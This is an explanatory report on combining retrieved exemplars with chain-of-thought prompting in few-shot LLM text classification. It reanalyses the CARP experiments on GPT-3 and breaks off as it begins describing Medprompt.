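# Retrieved Examples and Chain-of-Thought Prompting in Few-Shot LLM Classification: Why They Are Combined and How Reliable They Are

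## How retrieval and step-by-step reasoning are combined, and why

Text classification means giving a text one label from a fixed list. A bank might sort customers' messages by what each customer wants, and a film site might sort reviews into positive and negative. For years, engineers usually built such classifiers by fine-tuning a language model, which means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, on a large set of labelled texts. Large language models made a cheaper method practical, which uses a frozen model, meaning one whose weights are left unchanged. The user writes a prompt containing a description of the task, the list of labels and the new text, and the model generates a continuation that contains the label.

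The prompt can also include a few labelled texts, called exemplars. Prompting with no exemplars is zero-shot, and prompting with a handful is few-shot. Practitioners have since added two refinements. Retrieval picks the exemplars separately for each new text, usually the most similar ones in a labelled collection called the retrieval pool. Chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting has the model write out reasoning before it gives a label, whereas direct answering gives the label immediately. The two are easy to combine, and several well-known methods do so. It is harder to tell whether the combination is more useful than either refinement alone, because most published experiments test only part of it.

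### Choosing exemplars by similarity

OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) made few-shot prompting popular, and early experiments drew the exemplars at random. In *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) showed how much accuracy could depend on the draw. They tested GPT-3 with five random sets of exemplars on SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. Accuracy was 94.6, 95.0, 95.8, 93.9 and 86.9%, a gap of almost nine points between the best and worst sets.

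Their remedy was the first statement of the retrieval idea for GPT-3. An encoder, which is a smaller language model, turns each text into an embedding: a list of numbers, or vector, arranged so that texts with related meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. When both vectors have length 1, the denominator is 1, so the result is just u · v. K-nearest-neighbour retrieval computes this value between the new text and every text in the pool, and keeps the k texts with the highest values.

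Liu and colleagues first tested on 100 factual questions whether GPT-3 does better with exemplars close to the question being asked. It got 46% right with the ten closest training questions as exemplars and 31% with the ten farthest. They then used three exemplars from SST-2 to classify the sentiment of longer film reviews from IMDB. Random exemplars gave 87.95% accuracy on average, and retrieved ones gave 91.99%.

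The choice of encoder also mattered. An encoder fine-tuned on SST-2's own sentiment labels raised the figure to 93.43%, while one fine-tuned to judge general sentence similarity lowered it to 90.20%. A likely explanation is that two reviews of the same film can discuss the same things but reach opposite verdicts, and a classifier needs examples that resemble the input in what the labels measure, here sentiment. These results concern retrieval alone, since GPT-3 always answered directly, without step-by-step reasoning.

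Retrieval had become a research area of its own by 2024, when Luo, Xu and colleagues surveyed it in *In-context Learning with Retrieved Demonstrations for Language Models*. They also credit retrieval with reducing the biases that arise when a person picks the exemplars by hand.

### Reasoning before the label

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the other idea, which was to add a few sentences of reasoning between the input and output of each exemplar. Given eight such exemplars, a large model follows the pattern and writes its own reasoning before it answers. On GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems, this more than doubled the accuracy of the largest models in the GPT family and in PaLM, Google's model family at the time.

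In the same experiments, chain-of-thought prompting did not help models well below about 100 billion parameters, and on the easiest problems, which take a single step, the change was very small or negative. The second limit is a problem for classification because, as Guo, Zhang and Qin (2026) argue in *TextReasoningBench*, sorting texts depends mainly on grasping meaning and context, which does not naturally break down into steps of deduction. In their zero-shot tests on five classification datasets, chain-of-thought prompting typically gave larger models a gain of 1 to 3%.

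Writing out reasoning before the label can change the label because a language model produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends on everything before it. Under direct answering, the model draws the label y from p(y | prompt, x), where x is the new text. Under chain-of-thought prompting, it first draws the reasoning z from p(z | prompt, x) and then draws y from p(y | prompt, x, z), so the reasoning becomes part of the input that determines the label's probabilities.

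Wei and colleagues tested two rival explanations for the benefit of chain-of-thought prompting on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. In one variant, the model wrote a row of dots instead of the reasoning, which gave it extra computation. In the other, it wrote the reasoning after the answer. Both did about as well as ordinary few-shot prompting, so the benefit seems to depend on writing actual reasoning steps before the answer. This may or may not hold for classification.

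This report distinguishes two kinds of written reasoning. A rationale is the explanation attached to an exemplar in the prompt, and a reasoning trace is what the model writes about the new text. Adding an instruction such as "Let's think step by step" can produce a trace without any rationales.

### The combined procedure

*Large Language Models as Analogical Reasoners* (Yasunaga, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "retrieval-based CoT" for methods that retrieve worked examples for each problem.

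1. Embed every text in the retrieval pool and store the vectors.
2. Write a rationale for every pool item, from its text and its known label.
3. When a new text arrives, embed it with the same encoder and retrieve its k nearest neighbours.
4. Assemble the prompt: the task description and the labels, then the k exemplars, each with its rationale, then the new text.
5. Let the model generate a reasoning trace and a label.
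6. Optionally, repeat step 5 several times with some randomness and take the most frequent label.

The first two steps happen once, before any new text comes in. Step 2 takes the most work, because any item in a pool of thousands may turn up as a neighbour, so every item needs a rationale. Wei and colleagues could write eight rationales by hand, but for a pool this large it is more practical to have a language model write them.

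The reasoning for the examples can be generated in more than one way. CARP, a method for sentiment and topic classification (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2023, *Text Classification via Large Language Models*), gives the model each text with its correct label and prompts it for reasoning that supports the label. Medprompt, a method for medical exam questions (Nori, Lee and colleagues, 2023, *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*), has the model produce both reasoning and an answer for each question in the example pool, and discards the question if the answer is wrong. This filter removes some bad reasoning but, as Nori and colleagues acknowledge, it misses bad reasoning that happens to end in the right answer. It also removes the questions the model gets wrong, some of which could have been the most instructive examples.

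Step 6 takes a vote because a single run produces only one trace, and another trace might have led to a different label. Ideally, each label's probability would be averaged over all the traces the model could write, and Guo and colleagues point out that a vote over several runs approximates that average. The computation required grows in proportion to the number of runs. None of the six steps is specific to classification, and *Beyond Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes nearly the same pipeline for writing the wrong options in multiple-choice questions.

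Suppose a bank receives the message "I ordered a card two weeks ago. How long can this take?" Its embedding in this example is the unit vector (0.8, 0.6), though real embeddings have hundreds of entries or more. The pool holds three messages, also with unit vectors, so the new message's similarity to each one is the sum of two products.

| Pool message | Label | Vector | Similarity to the new message |
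|---|---|---|---|
| My new card should have come on Monday and there is no sign of it. | card not arrived | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96 |
| How long does a new card take to reach me? | delivery time | (1, 0) | 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.80 |
| Someone took my card on the train. | lost or stolen card | (0, 1) | 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.60 |

With k = 2, retrieval keeps the first two messages and drops the third. The finished prompt, nearest neighbour first, looks like this:

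```
Decide what the customer's message is about. Choose one label:
card not arrived, delivery time, lost or stolen card.
Give your reasoning first, then the label.
```

Message: My new card should have come on Monday and there is no sign of it.
Reasoning: The customer names a date that has passed and says the card
is still missing. This reports a late card.
Label: card not arrived

Message: How long does a new card take to reach me?
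Reasoning: The customer asks about the usual wait and does not say that
a card is late.
Label: delivery time

Message: I ordered a card two weeks ago. How long can this take?
Reasoning:
```

The model continues from the last line. A good trace would state that the message is phrased as a question about delivery times but also mentions a two-week wait, and it would probably end with the label "card not arrived". A majority vote between the two neighbours would have tied because their labels differ. The label consensus, which is the share of retrieved exemplars that carry the most common label, is therefore only one half.

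### Why combine them, and why it might not help

Retrieval was originally proposed for classification partly because prompt length was limited. Sun and colleagues used a version of GPT-3 that accepted at most 4,096 tokens (word pieces), so only a small fraction of the training data fit in a prompt. Retrieval makes it possible to draw on all the training data, a few examples at a time. This argument is much weaker for newer models, which accept far longer prompts.

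The argument from relevance has held up better. In *Mitigating Boundary Ambiguity and Inherent Bias for Text Classification*, Lu, Tian and colleagues (2024) studied tasks with more than fifty labels, many of them easy to confuse. Without exemplars, gpt-3.5-turbo chose correctly 94.29% of the time between two labels and 32.51% of the time among sixty. Accuracy also fell as the labels became more alike, in models of up to about 70 billion parameters, and a version of gpt-3.5-turbo with a longer context declined similarly. A small, fixed set of exemplars cannot illustrate sixty labels or the differences between them. Retrieved exemplars at least tend to illustrate the labels that could plausibly fit the input, as the two card messages did.

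Reasoning, by contrast, is used to weigh the cues within the sentence being classified. Sun and colleagues attribute part of the gap between frozen and fine-tuned models to constructions such as negation, concession and irony, in which individual words can suggest the opposite of what the sentence means. One of their sample reviews calls a screenplay "so clever you want to hate it", which is praise even though "hate" suggests a negative review. Retrieval may find similarly worded examples with either label, so the examples alone may not be enough to classify the sentence correctly.

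Rationales are meant to connect retrieval with step-by-step reasoning. An example without a rationale shows only which label a text received, while a rationale adds which feature of the text mattered, such as the date that had passed in the first card message. People can also read and correct the rationales, which they cannot do with a model's weights.

There is some evidence that retrieval still helps once the model is reasoning, though it comes from arithmetic. Yasunaga and colleagues tested text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3, on GSM8K. The model solved 50% of the problems with an instruction to reason and no exemplars, 54% with five fixed exemplars that included rationales, and 57% with five retrieved ones. But it solved 61% when it first made up and solved its own related problems, so a model that can do this has less need of a pool of exemplars to retrieve from.

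Reasoning is redundant if the retrieved neighbours already settle the label, and the exemplars may be redundant if the model reasons well without them. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found redundant exemplars on two mathematics benchmarks. For strong models, such as the larger ones in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series, eight retrieved exemplars with worked solutions mostly did no better than a plain instruction to reason, and sometimes did worse. Earlier gains on GSM8K had come largely from formatting, because the usual scoring script searched for the answer in the wrong place unless exemplars had shown the model where to put it. Some weaker and older models did still learn something from the exemplars.

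How far that carries over to classification is debatable. A model can learn the rules of arithmetic in training because they are the same everywhere, but a bank chooses its own list of message types. Exemplars can show how the bank separates a late card from a question about delivery, which the model can't work out by reasoning alone. Exemplars should therefore be redundant where labels have their ordinary meanings, as with positive and negative reviews, and less so where someone has made up the labels for a particular purpose.

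The other worry is that errors in retrieval may cause errors in reasoning, and vice versa. A mislabelled item in the pool reaches the prompt with a rationale supporting the wrong label, because a model given a label will generate reasons for it. This happens with correct labels too. In a sample prompt from Sun and colleagues' paper, the snippet "noyce films it more as a shocking history lesson than as drama" is labelled positive, and the generated rationale counts "more", "shocking" and "drama" among its positive words.

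Correct rationales can also mislead. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision* (2026) distinguishes a rationale's reliability from its relevance. A rationale may be correct for its own question but useless for the new one, and two questions with similar wording may need different solutions. Yasunaga and colleagues examined 50 of their method's failures on mathematics problems and attributed eight to over-reliance on particular exemplars. The model had generated those exemplars itself, but nothing suggests that retrieved ones avoid the problem. Because the label depends partly on the reasoning trace, a faulty trace can also produce a wrong label where direct answering would have given the right one.

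### The four-way comparison

To find out whether the combination earns its keep, an experimenter has to measure accuracy under four conditions on the same texts: neither technique (N), retrieval only (R), reasoning only (C, for chain of thought) and both (B). The interaction is then

I = B − R − C + N

I is zero if the combined gain equals the sum of the two separate gains, and positive if it is larger. It is negative if the combined gain is smaller, as would happen if the two methods were redundant.

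Lu and colleagues report all four cells for three models, averaged over four datasets of user requests with many labels. They did not choose their exemplars by similarity, so their results apply to exemplars in general and cannot be used to settle the question about retrieval, but they are an example of how to read the arithmetic.

| Model | Neither | Exemplars only | Reasoning only | Both | Interaction |
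|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 40.24 | 53.27 | 49.60 | 54.26 | −8.37 |
| LLaMA2-70B-Chat | 37.20 | 26.45 | 13.82 | 40.31 | +37.24 |
| Qwen-72B-Chat | 47.04 | 54.40 | 46.99 | 53.95 | −0.40 |

In the first row, the techniques look redundant, since each helps a good deal alone but adding the second to the first brings little. In the second row, the interaction is 37 points, but using both techniques beats using neither by only about three points. The interaction is so large because each technique alone made performance much worse. An interaction is therefore almost meaningless without the results for all four conditions (neither technique, each one alone, and both).

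The first row also shows why many published breakdowns of each technique's contribution deserve suspicion. Exemplars add 13.03 points for gpt-3.5-turbo if they are added first and 4.66 if they are added after reasoning. The difference is the interaction. When a study adds techniques one at a time and reports the gain from each, those gains therefore depend partly on the order in which the techniques were added. Nori and colleagues acknowledge this about their own results and advise readers to treat the contributions as approximations.

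High accuracies push the interaction below zero even when neither technique interferes with the other. Suppose N is 90% and each technique halves the remaining errors, whatever else is in the prompt. Then R and C are both 95%, B is 97.5%, and I is −2.5 points. The interaction is also noisier than any single accuracy, because it combines four of them. If each accuracy has an independent standard error of one point, the interaction has a standard error of two points, which is at least as large as many of the gains at issue.

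R also depends on what the "neither" condition contains. If its prompt has no exemplars, R measures the effect of having exemplars at all plus the effect of choosing them well. Only a comparison with the same number of random or fixed exemplars isolates the effect of choosing them well. Voting over several runs in only the combined condition further confounds the comparison.

Reasoning-trained models have more recently made it harder to test what reasoning contributes, because they reason at length without being prompted to, and an experimenter may be able to reduce that reasoning but not turn it off. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026) lowered the reasoning setting on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and accuracy changed by less than a point on each of three classification tasks, one of them a set of bank queries. But the lower setting cut the reasoning on those tasks by only 12 to 30%, so this was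 a weak test.

### Accuracy, plausibility and faithfulness

The four-way comparison checks only whether the label is right. A reasoning trace also raises the questions of whether it is plausible and whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output.

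A response can easily have some of the three properties without the others. Suppose the model labels the example message "card not arrived", and its trace cites the two weeks of waiting. The label is correct and a bank clerk would find the trace sensible, but the model may have chosen the label only because the nearest exemplar had the same one. If deleting "two weeks ago" from the message didn't change the label, that would be a reason to doubt that the waiting time had decided it. A trace can also faithfully report a bad reason for a wrong label.

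Retrieval makes this problem more pressing because it adds the neighbours' labels to the prompt, where they can influence the answer without appearing in the trace. The rationales also show the model what a good explanation sounds like, which could make its traces more convincing without making them truer.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement cannot test whether an explanation is faithful, because people who could tell how the model had reached its output would not need the explanation. Correct labels cannot test this either, since an explanation can faithfully describe how the model made a mistake. They imagine a system that explains its output by highlighting random content words in a text when it is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system than without it, because the highlights would help them recognize correct answers, but the highlights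 would have nothing to do with how the system worked.

In the founding paper on chain-of-thought prompting, Wei and colleagues examined 50 arithmetic problems that one model had answered correctly and found the written reasoning sound in all but two. This result leaves open whether the reasoning produced the answers. Wei and colleagues wrote that a chain of thought suggests how the model "might have arrived" at its answer, and called a full account of the underlying computation an open question.

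An unfaithful trace does little harm when only accuracy matters, such as when a bank wants its messages sent to the right queue. At the other extreme, Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome.

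They also argue that faithfulness should be judged by degree, for a particular model and set of inputs, rather than as a yes-or-no property, because any explanation short enough to read leaves something out and will fail in some cases. This is hard to measure because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Researchers instead rely on proxies, such as altering the trace and checking whether the label changes. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), these proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness, and their results can vary across tasks and models.

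## Sentiment and topic classification with GPT-3: the CARP experiments

The 2023 test of CARP (Clue And Reasoning Prompting) by Sun and colleagues is one of the few classification experiments to compare prompts with retrieved examples, with reasoning, with both, and with neither. They ran it on text-davinci-003, the version of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters. That model is now several generations old, so the accuracies are mostly of historical interest, but the design is still useful. Sun and colleagues combined each of three ways of choosing examples with each of three ways of answering, on five datasets, so readers can check whether the benefits of retrieval and reasoning overlap.

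### From clues to a label

CARP splits the reasoning trace into two parts. The model first lists clues, such as keywords, tone or references, and then reasons from them to a conclusion before naming the label. The first part is meant to collect the surface evidence and the second to weigh it.

The exemplars follow the same layout. Given each training text and its correct label, GPT-3 wrote the clues (at most 15 words) and then the rationale (at most 50 words). In one snippet, labelled negative, the reviewer predicts that a film will please action fans "but the film's interests may be too narrow" for anyone else. GPT-3 listed "enthusiastic", "action" and "adventure" as positive clues and "narrow" and "crossover" as negative ones. As intended, its rationale based the negative label on the clause after "but".

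In a less reassuring example from the paper, the rationale for a newswire story labelled as an acquisition cites silicon, rubber and the name of the Reuter news agency as evidence. Rubber does not suggest a takeover, but the model was given the label when it was asked for the rationale.

Sun and colleagues checked the quality of 500 rationales by prompting GPT-3 to judge whether each one supported the decision. The output was yes for about 96% of the rationales for film reviews and 95% of those for news stories. This is weak evidence because GPT-3 had also generated the rationales. They also report a "logic faithful" score, which measures whether a rationale follows from the text, not whether it reflects what produced the label.

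For each new text, the prompt contains 16 exemplars, chosen in one of three ways:

- at random from the training set;
- by similarity under SimCSE, a general-purpose sentence encoder;
- by similarity under RoBERTa-Large, an encoder far smaller than GPT-3, after fine-tuning on the labels of the dataset in question.

Sun and colleagues combined each of these with direct answering, plain chain-of-thought prompting in the "let's think step by step" style, and CARP. They also ran all three without examples.

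### Accuracy on five datasets

MR, like SST-2, consists of film-review snippets labelled positive or negative. AG News has four news topics, while R8 and R52 are Reuters newswire stories with 8 and 52 topics. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

| Exemplars | Answering | SST-2 | AG News | R8 | R52 | MR | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Direct | 91.55 | 90.72 | 90.19 | 89.06 | 88.69 | 90.04 |
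| None | Plain CoT | 92.11 | 91.25 | 90.48 | 91.24 | 89.37 | 90.89 |
| None | CARP | 93.01 | 92.60 | 91.75 | 91.80 | 89.94 | 91.82 |
| Random | Direct | 92.36 | 91.74 | 91.58 | 91.56 | 89.15 | 91.28 |
| Random | Plain CoT | 94.56 | 95.02 | 92.49 | 92.03 | 89.91 | 92.80 |
| Random | CARP | 96.20 | 95.18 | 97.60 | 96.19 | 90.03 | 95.04 |
| General encoder | Direct | 93.90 | 93.50 | 94.36 | 92.40 | 89.59 | 92.75 |
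| General encoder | Plain CoT | 94.21 | 94.28 | 95.07 | 92.98 | 90.27 | 93.36 |
| General encoder | CARP | 95.69 | 95.25 | 97.83 | 96.27 | 90.74 | 95.16 |
| Task-trained encoder | Direct | 94.01 | 94.14 | 95.57 | 95.79 | 90.90 | 94.08 |
| Task-trained encoder | Plain CoT | 95.48 | 94.89 | 95.59 | 95.89 | 90.17 | 94.40 |
| Task-trained encoder | CARP | 96.80 | 95.99 | 98.29 | 96.82 | 91.90 | 95.97 |
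| (fine-tuned RoBERTa alone) | | 95.99 | 95.55 | 97.76 | 96.42 | 91.16 | 95.38 |

Two of these averages differ from the ones in the paper. For the general encoder, Sun and colleagues give 94.05 for direct answering and 93.69 for plain CoT, but the accuracies in those rows average 92.75 and 93.36. Correcting the averages changes the conclusions. With this encoder, plain CoT raises accuracy by 0.61 points instead of lowering it by 0.36, and switching to the task-trained encoder under direct answering adds 1.33 points instead of 0.03. A later table in the paper repeats both rows with the right averages. The other averages match their rows to within 0.01 and are given here as printed. The paper appeared in *Findings of EMNLP* in December 2023, and its ACL Anthology page lists no correction.

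CARP beat plain CoT on every dataset with every choice of exemplars. With random exemplars, its lead was larger on news topics (5.11 points on R8 and 4.16 on R52) than on film reviews (1.64 on SST-2 and 0.12 on MR). The pattern was weaker with the task-trained encoder, where R8 still gained most (2.70) but R52 gained least (0.93). Sun and colleagues credit CARP's handling of negation, irony and similar constructions, but if that were the main reason, the film reviews should have gained most. Perhaps the list of clues helps the model connect a news story with one of many topic names.

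Some of the gain may also come from keeping to the list of labels. Asked whether the SST-2 snippet "press the delete key" was positive or negative, GPT-3 answered "Neutral" under direct answering, and under plain CoT it wrote that the sentiment was impossible to determine. With the CARP prompt it chose "Negative", reasoning that deleting something is a negative action. An answer outside the list always counts as an error, so a prompt that pushes the model to pick a listed label can raise accuracy even when its reasoning is weak.

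Finally, Sun and colleagues sampled several answers from CARP for each text and added up the probabilities for each label. This raised the average from 95.97 to 96.38 and beat the best earlier results on four of the five datasets.

### How far the gains overlap

To isolate the choice of exemplars, the "neither" condition in the interaction is here direct answering with random exemplars. With the task-trained encoder as the retriever:

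Plain CoT: 94.40 − 94.08 − 92.80 + 91.28 = −1.20

CARP: 95.97 − 94.08 − 95.04 + 91.28 = −1.87

Plain CoT adds 1.52 points with random exemplars but only 0.32 with well-chosen ones, while CARP adds 3.76 with random exemplars and 1.89 with well-chosen ones. The interaction is negative on all five datasets for plain CoT and on four for CARP, with MR practically zero (+0.12).

Part of the overlap arises because accuracy is already close to its ceiling. With random exemplars, direct answering misclassifies 8.72% of the texts, and plain CoT removes 17% of those errors. With the task-trained retriever, direct answering misclassifies 5.92%. Removing the same share of these errors would have added 1.03 points, but plain CoT added only 0.32. By this estimate, the ceiling explains about 0.5 points of the 1.2-point overlap, and the rest looks like real redundancy. For CARP, the same calculation predicts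 a gain of 2.55 points, while the actual gain was 1.89, so the ceiling explains about two-thirds of the overlap.

That assumes 100% accuracy is attainable, which is doubtful because some test labels are probably wrong or arguable. If the best attainable average were 97%, the predicted gain for CARP would drop to 1.92 points, almost exactly what Sun and colleagues found. The predicted gain for plain CoT would be 0.78 points, still more than twice the actual gain. The evidence for redundancy is therefore stronger for plain CoT than for CARP.

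The comparison also changes if "neither" means no exemplars at all. Adding 16 random exemplars raises direct answering by 1.24 points and CARP by 3.22, so exemplars and reasoning reinforce each other at this stage. Choosing the exemplars with the general encoder instead of at random then adds 1.47 points to direct answering but only 0.12 to CARP. The task-trained encoder adds 2.80 and 0.93. CARP apparently benefits much more from having worked examples of its format than from having examples similar to the input.

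Much of this depends on a single row, CARP with random exemplars, and there is reason to doubt it. The later table covers smaller test sets of 728 to 1,027 texts. For direct answering and plain CoT with either retriever, its accuracies match the full-size ones to two decimals, which would be very unlikely if Sun and colleagues had measured them on different sets of texts. But CARP with random exemplars averages 92.72 in the later table instead of 95.04. Its five accuracies are also the same as those in the row for CARP without exemplars, so at least one of the two rows is probably a copying mistake.

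With the figures from this table, CARP's interaction shrinks from −1.87 to −0.41, while plain CoT's shrinks from −1.20 to −0.95. The sampling error is also hard to state. If we treat the four accuracies as independent, plain CoT's interaction has a standard error of about 0.4 points if the results come from the full test sets and about 0.8 if they come from the smaller ones. The interaction is negative in every version of the calculation that starts from random exemplars, but the size of the overlap is uncertain, especially for CARP.

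### Taking the exemplars apart

Sun and colleagues also ran ablations, removing one part of the method at a time. They used the task-trained retriever and reported accuracy on SST-2 and R8.

| Exemplars contain | SST-2 | R8 |
|---|---|---|
| Text, clues, rationale and label | 96.80 | 98.29 |
| No label | 96.53 | 98.18 |
| No rationale | 95.72 | 97.82 |
| No clues | 95.48 | 95.29 |
| No text | 92.28 | 94.18 |

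Removing the labels lowered accuracy on SST-2 by 0.27 points, or about five of its 1,821 test sentences. This test can't show that exemplar labels hardly matter, because deleting the label line still leaves the label in the prompt. GPT-3 was given the correct label when it wrote the clues and rationales, and the rationales tend to end by stating it, as in "the overall sentiment of the input is negative". Measuring what the labels contribute would require removing the clues and rationales too, or replacing them with ones that support a wrong label.

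Removing the texts lowered accuracy far more, by 4.52 points on SST-2. The resulting 92.28% is below the 93.01% that CARP reached with no exemplars, so clues and rationales without the sentences they refer to reduced accuracy there. On R8 they still helped (94.18% against 91.75% with no exemplars).

Removing the clues lowered accuracy more than removing the rationales, particularly on R8, where accuracy fell by 3.00 points without clues and 0.47 without rationales. On SST-2, accuracy without clues fell to 95.48%, the same as plain CoT with the same retriever. This suggests that the clue list accounts for most of CARP's lead over plain CoT. There is only slight evidence for Sun and colleagues' further claim that keywords play the key role among the clues. Dropping keywords and phrases from the instruction lowered SST-2 accuracy by 0.59 points and dropping contextual information lowered it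 by 0.57, a difference of less than one test sentence.

In another test, Sun and colleagues changed the words that stand for the labels. Accuracy on SST-2 was 96.86% with "positive" and "negative", 95.66% with "one" and "two", and 95.06% with the meaningless "Cf" and "Ng", so GPT-3 could learn arbitrary label words from the exemplars with little loss of accuracy. When they swapped "positive" and "negative", so that "negative" stood for praise, accuracy dropped to 64.63%.

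That last figure is more informative than it looks. A model that followed the exemplars completely would have stayed near 97%, since the swap is only a change of code. A model that ignored them and used the words in their ordinary sense would have scored about 3%. If every answer came from one of these two policies, the share q that followed the exemplars would satisfy

0.6463 = 0.9686q + 0.0314(1 − q)

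which gives q ≈ 0.66. GPT-3 thus took the new meaning from the exemplars about two-thirds of the time and fell back on the ordinary meaning in the rest. Sun and colleagues do not say whether they rewrote the clues and rationales to match the swapped words. If they did not, the exemplars contradicted themselves and the figure is harder to interpret. Either way, the swap is consistent across the prompt, unlike in the experiments where other researchers gave exemplars random labels.

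The order of the exemplars also affected accuracy. With the task-trained retriever, placing the most similar exemplar last, next to the new text, gave 96.80% on SST-2, while a random order gave 95.99%. With the general encoder, placing the most similar exemplar last gave 96.39%, while placing it first gave 95.22%. These differences are about as large as many of the gains the paper attributes to reasoning.

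### When labelled data is scarce

Few-shot prompting is most attractive when labelled texts are scarce, and Sun and colleagues tested this by shrinking the retrieval pool to between 16 and 1,024 texts per class. They retrieved 16 exemplars with the general encoder, and compared GPT-3 with a RoBERTa fine-tuned on the same reduced data. Averaged over the five datasets, their results come to:

| Texts per class | Fine-tuned RoBERTa | Direct answering | Plain CoT | CARP |
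|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 34.83 | 88.79 | 89.11 | 89.65 |
| 128 | 45.98 | 89.80 | 90.05 | 90.25 |
| 256 | 53.38 | 90.64 | 91.01 | 92.02 |
| 512 | 65.37 | 92.51 | 93.61 | 93.61 |
| 1,024 | 85.39 | 93.32 | 94.19 | 94.96 |

With 16 texts per class, CARP matches supervised models with 1,024, as the abstract emphasizes, but so does direct answering with the same exemplars (88.79 against 85.39). The match is therefore due to GPT-3 rather than to CARP, which scored less than a point above direct answering and about half a point above plain CoT at that size. Plain CoT beat CARP in eight of the 25 combinations of dataset and pool size, including three of the five datasets at both 256 and 512 texts per class. CARP's one-point average lead over plain CoT at 256 comes entirely from R52, where it scored 95.85%, oddly higher than its 94.36% with twice the data.

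In this table, direct answering averages 90.04% and CARP 91.82% with no exemplars, so a pool of 16 texts per class appears to have made both worse. This is hard to reconcile with the main results, in which random exemplars helped. On SST-2 the pool would contain 32 reviews, and picking 16 of those should not be much worse than picking at random. The pool sizes also can't be quite right, because neither R52 nor R8 can supply 1,024 texts for every class. R52 has 5,905 training texts across 52 classes, an average of about 114 per class, and R8 averages about 618.

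RoBERTa's scores may be unreliable too. After training on 256 positive and 256 negative reviews, it classified 53.89% of SST-2 correctly, when guessing would get about half. The training probably failed, since 512 reviews should contain enough to learn more than that. Badly tuned baselines are a common problem in this field. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress in Text Classification?* (2022), a review since extended to methods published up to May 2026, Scherp, Diera and colleagues found that reported accuracies for the same BERT model on the same data differ by as much as 13 points. They attribute such gaps largely to choices like the learning rate. The low-resource results are therefore weak evidence of how much labelled data a well-trained small classifier would need to catch up.

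### A retriever that has already learned the task

With the full training sets, RoBERTa alone averages 95.38%. CARP averages 95.04% with random exemplars and 95.16% with exemplars selected using the general encoder. It outperforms RoBERTa only when it uses the fine-tuned RoBERTa to select exemplars, which raises its average to 95.97%. In that setting, CARP is better on all five datasets, by 0.40 to 0.81 points.

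Retrieving examples with the fine-tuned RoBERTa is a serious confound. Fine-tuning moves texts with the same label closer together in the embedding space, because RoBERTa's last layer predicts the label from the same vector that the retriever uses. The 16 nearest neighbours of a new text will therefore mostly have the label RoBERTa would have given it. GPT-3 thus receives something close to RoBERTa's prediction, in the form of 16 examples with clues and rationales that support their labels.

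GPT-3's weights stay frozen, but CARP's fine-tuned retriever is a second model trained on every available label, 96,000 of them in the case of AG News. The code released by Sun and colleagues includes these fine-tuned models and scripts for training them. Anyone who can build this retriever already has a classifier with an average accuracy of 95.38%, so GPT-3's contribution is best measured as the 0.59 points by which CARP exceeds that figure. When GPT-3 answers directly, it scores 94.08%, which is 1.30 points below the model that chose its exemplars.

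Scherp and colleagues write that evaluations such as CARP's use only a few examples and not the full training set. Each prompt does contain only a few examples, but the retriever behind the best results uses the full training set. This doesn't affect their general conclusion that prompted models mostly do not beat small fine-tuned models when labelled data is plentiful, and that a frozen model is the better choice when it is not.

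One result is good evidence that GPT-3 was doing more than repeating RoBERTa's predictions. Sun and colleagues classified SST-2 using exemplars from Yelp, a collection of customer reviews, and a retriever fine-tuned on Yelp. A RoBERTa classifier trained on Yelp got 88.78% of SST-2 right, 7.21 points less than one trained on SST-2 itself. CARP lost only 0.51 points and scored 96.29%. If GPT-3 had only been repeating RoBERTa's predictions, CARP's accuracy should have fallen much further. However, CARP scored almost the same, 96.20%, with random SST-2 exemplars, so the retriever contributed almost nothing in this test. GPT-3 could already distinguish praise from complaint well enough, and the result might have been different on a test with labels invented for a particular purpose.

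Fine-tuning soon regained the lead. *Pushing The Limit of LLM Capacity for Text Classification* (2024) reports an ensemble of fine-tuned language models that beat CARP's best results, including those from voting, on SST-2, AG News and MR. For frozen models, the closest thing to an update is the benchmark by Guo and colleagues, which includes SST-2 and AG News. They found that plain CoT gave larger models modest gains, in line with the 0.85 points it added to GPT-3 without exemplars. They also found that sampling several traces and voting often multiplied the number of tokens by ten or more for little improvement, so CARP's extra 0.41 points from voting seems a small gain for the added computation. But their tests had no exemplars, so they can't show whether the overlap between retrieval and reasoning persists in newer models.

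The most obvious control missing from the CARP experiments is a plain vote among the labels of the 16 retrieved exemplars. Without it, readers cannot tell how many of GPT-3's correct answers the retrieved labels alone would have produced.

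## Medical exam questions: Medprompt on GPT-4 and the later test on o1-preview

In classification with fixed labels, one of the main advantages of retrieval is that a neighbour's label is itself evidence about the new text. Medprompt, the method that Nori and colleagues developed for medical exams, combines retrieval and reasoning without this advantage. Option B in one multiple-choice question is unrelated to option B in the next, so a vote among retrieved labels would be meaningless. The retrieved exemplars can still show the model relevant facts, a way of reasoning and the expected format.

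The Medprompt study tested OpenAI's GPT-4, with its weights frozen, mainly on MedQA, a set of 1,273 four-option questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

### The algorithm

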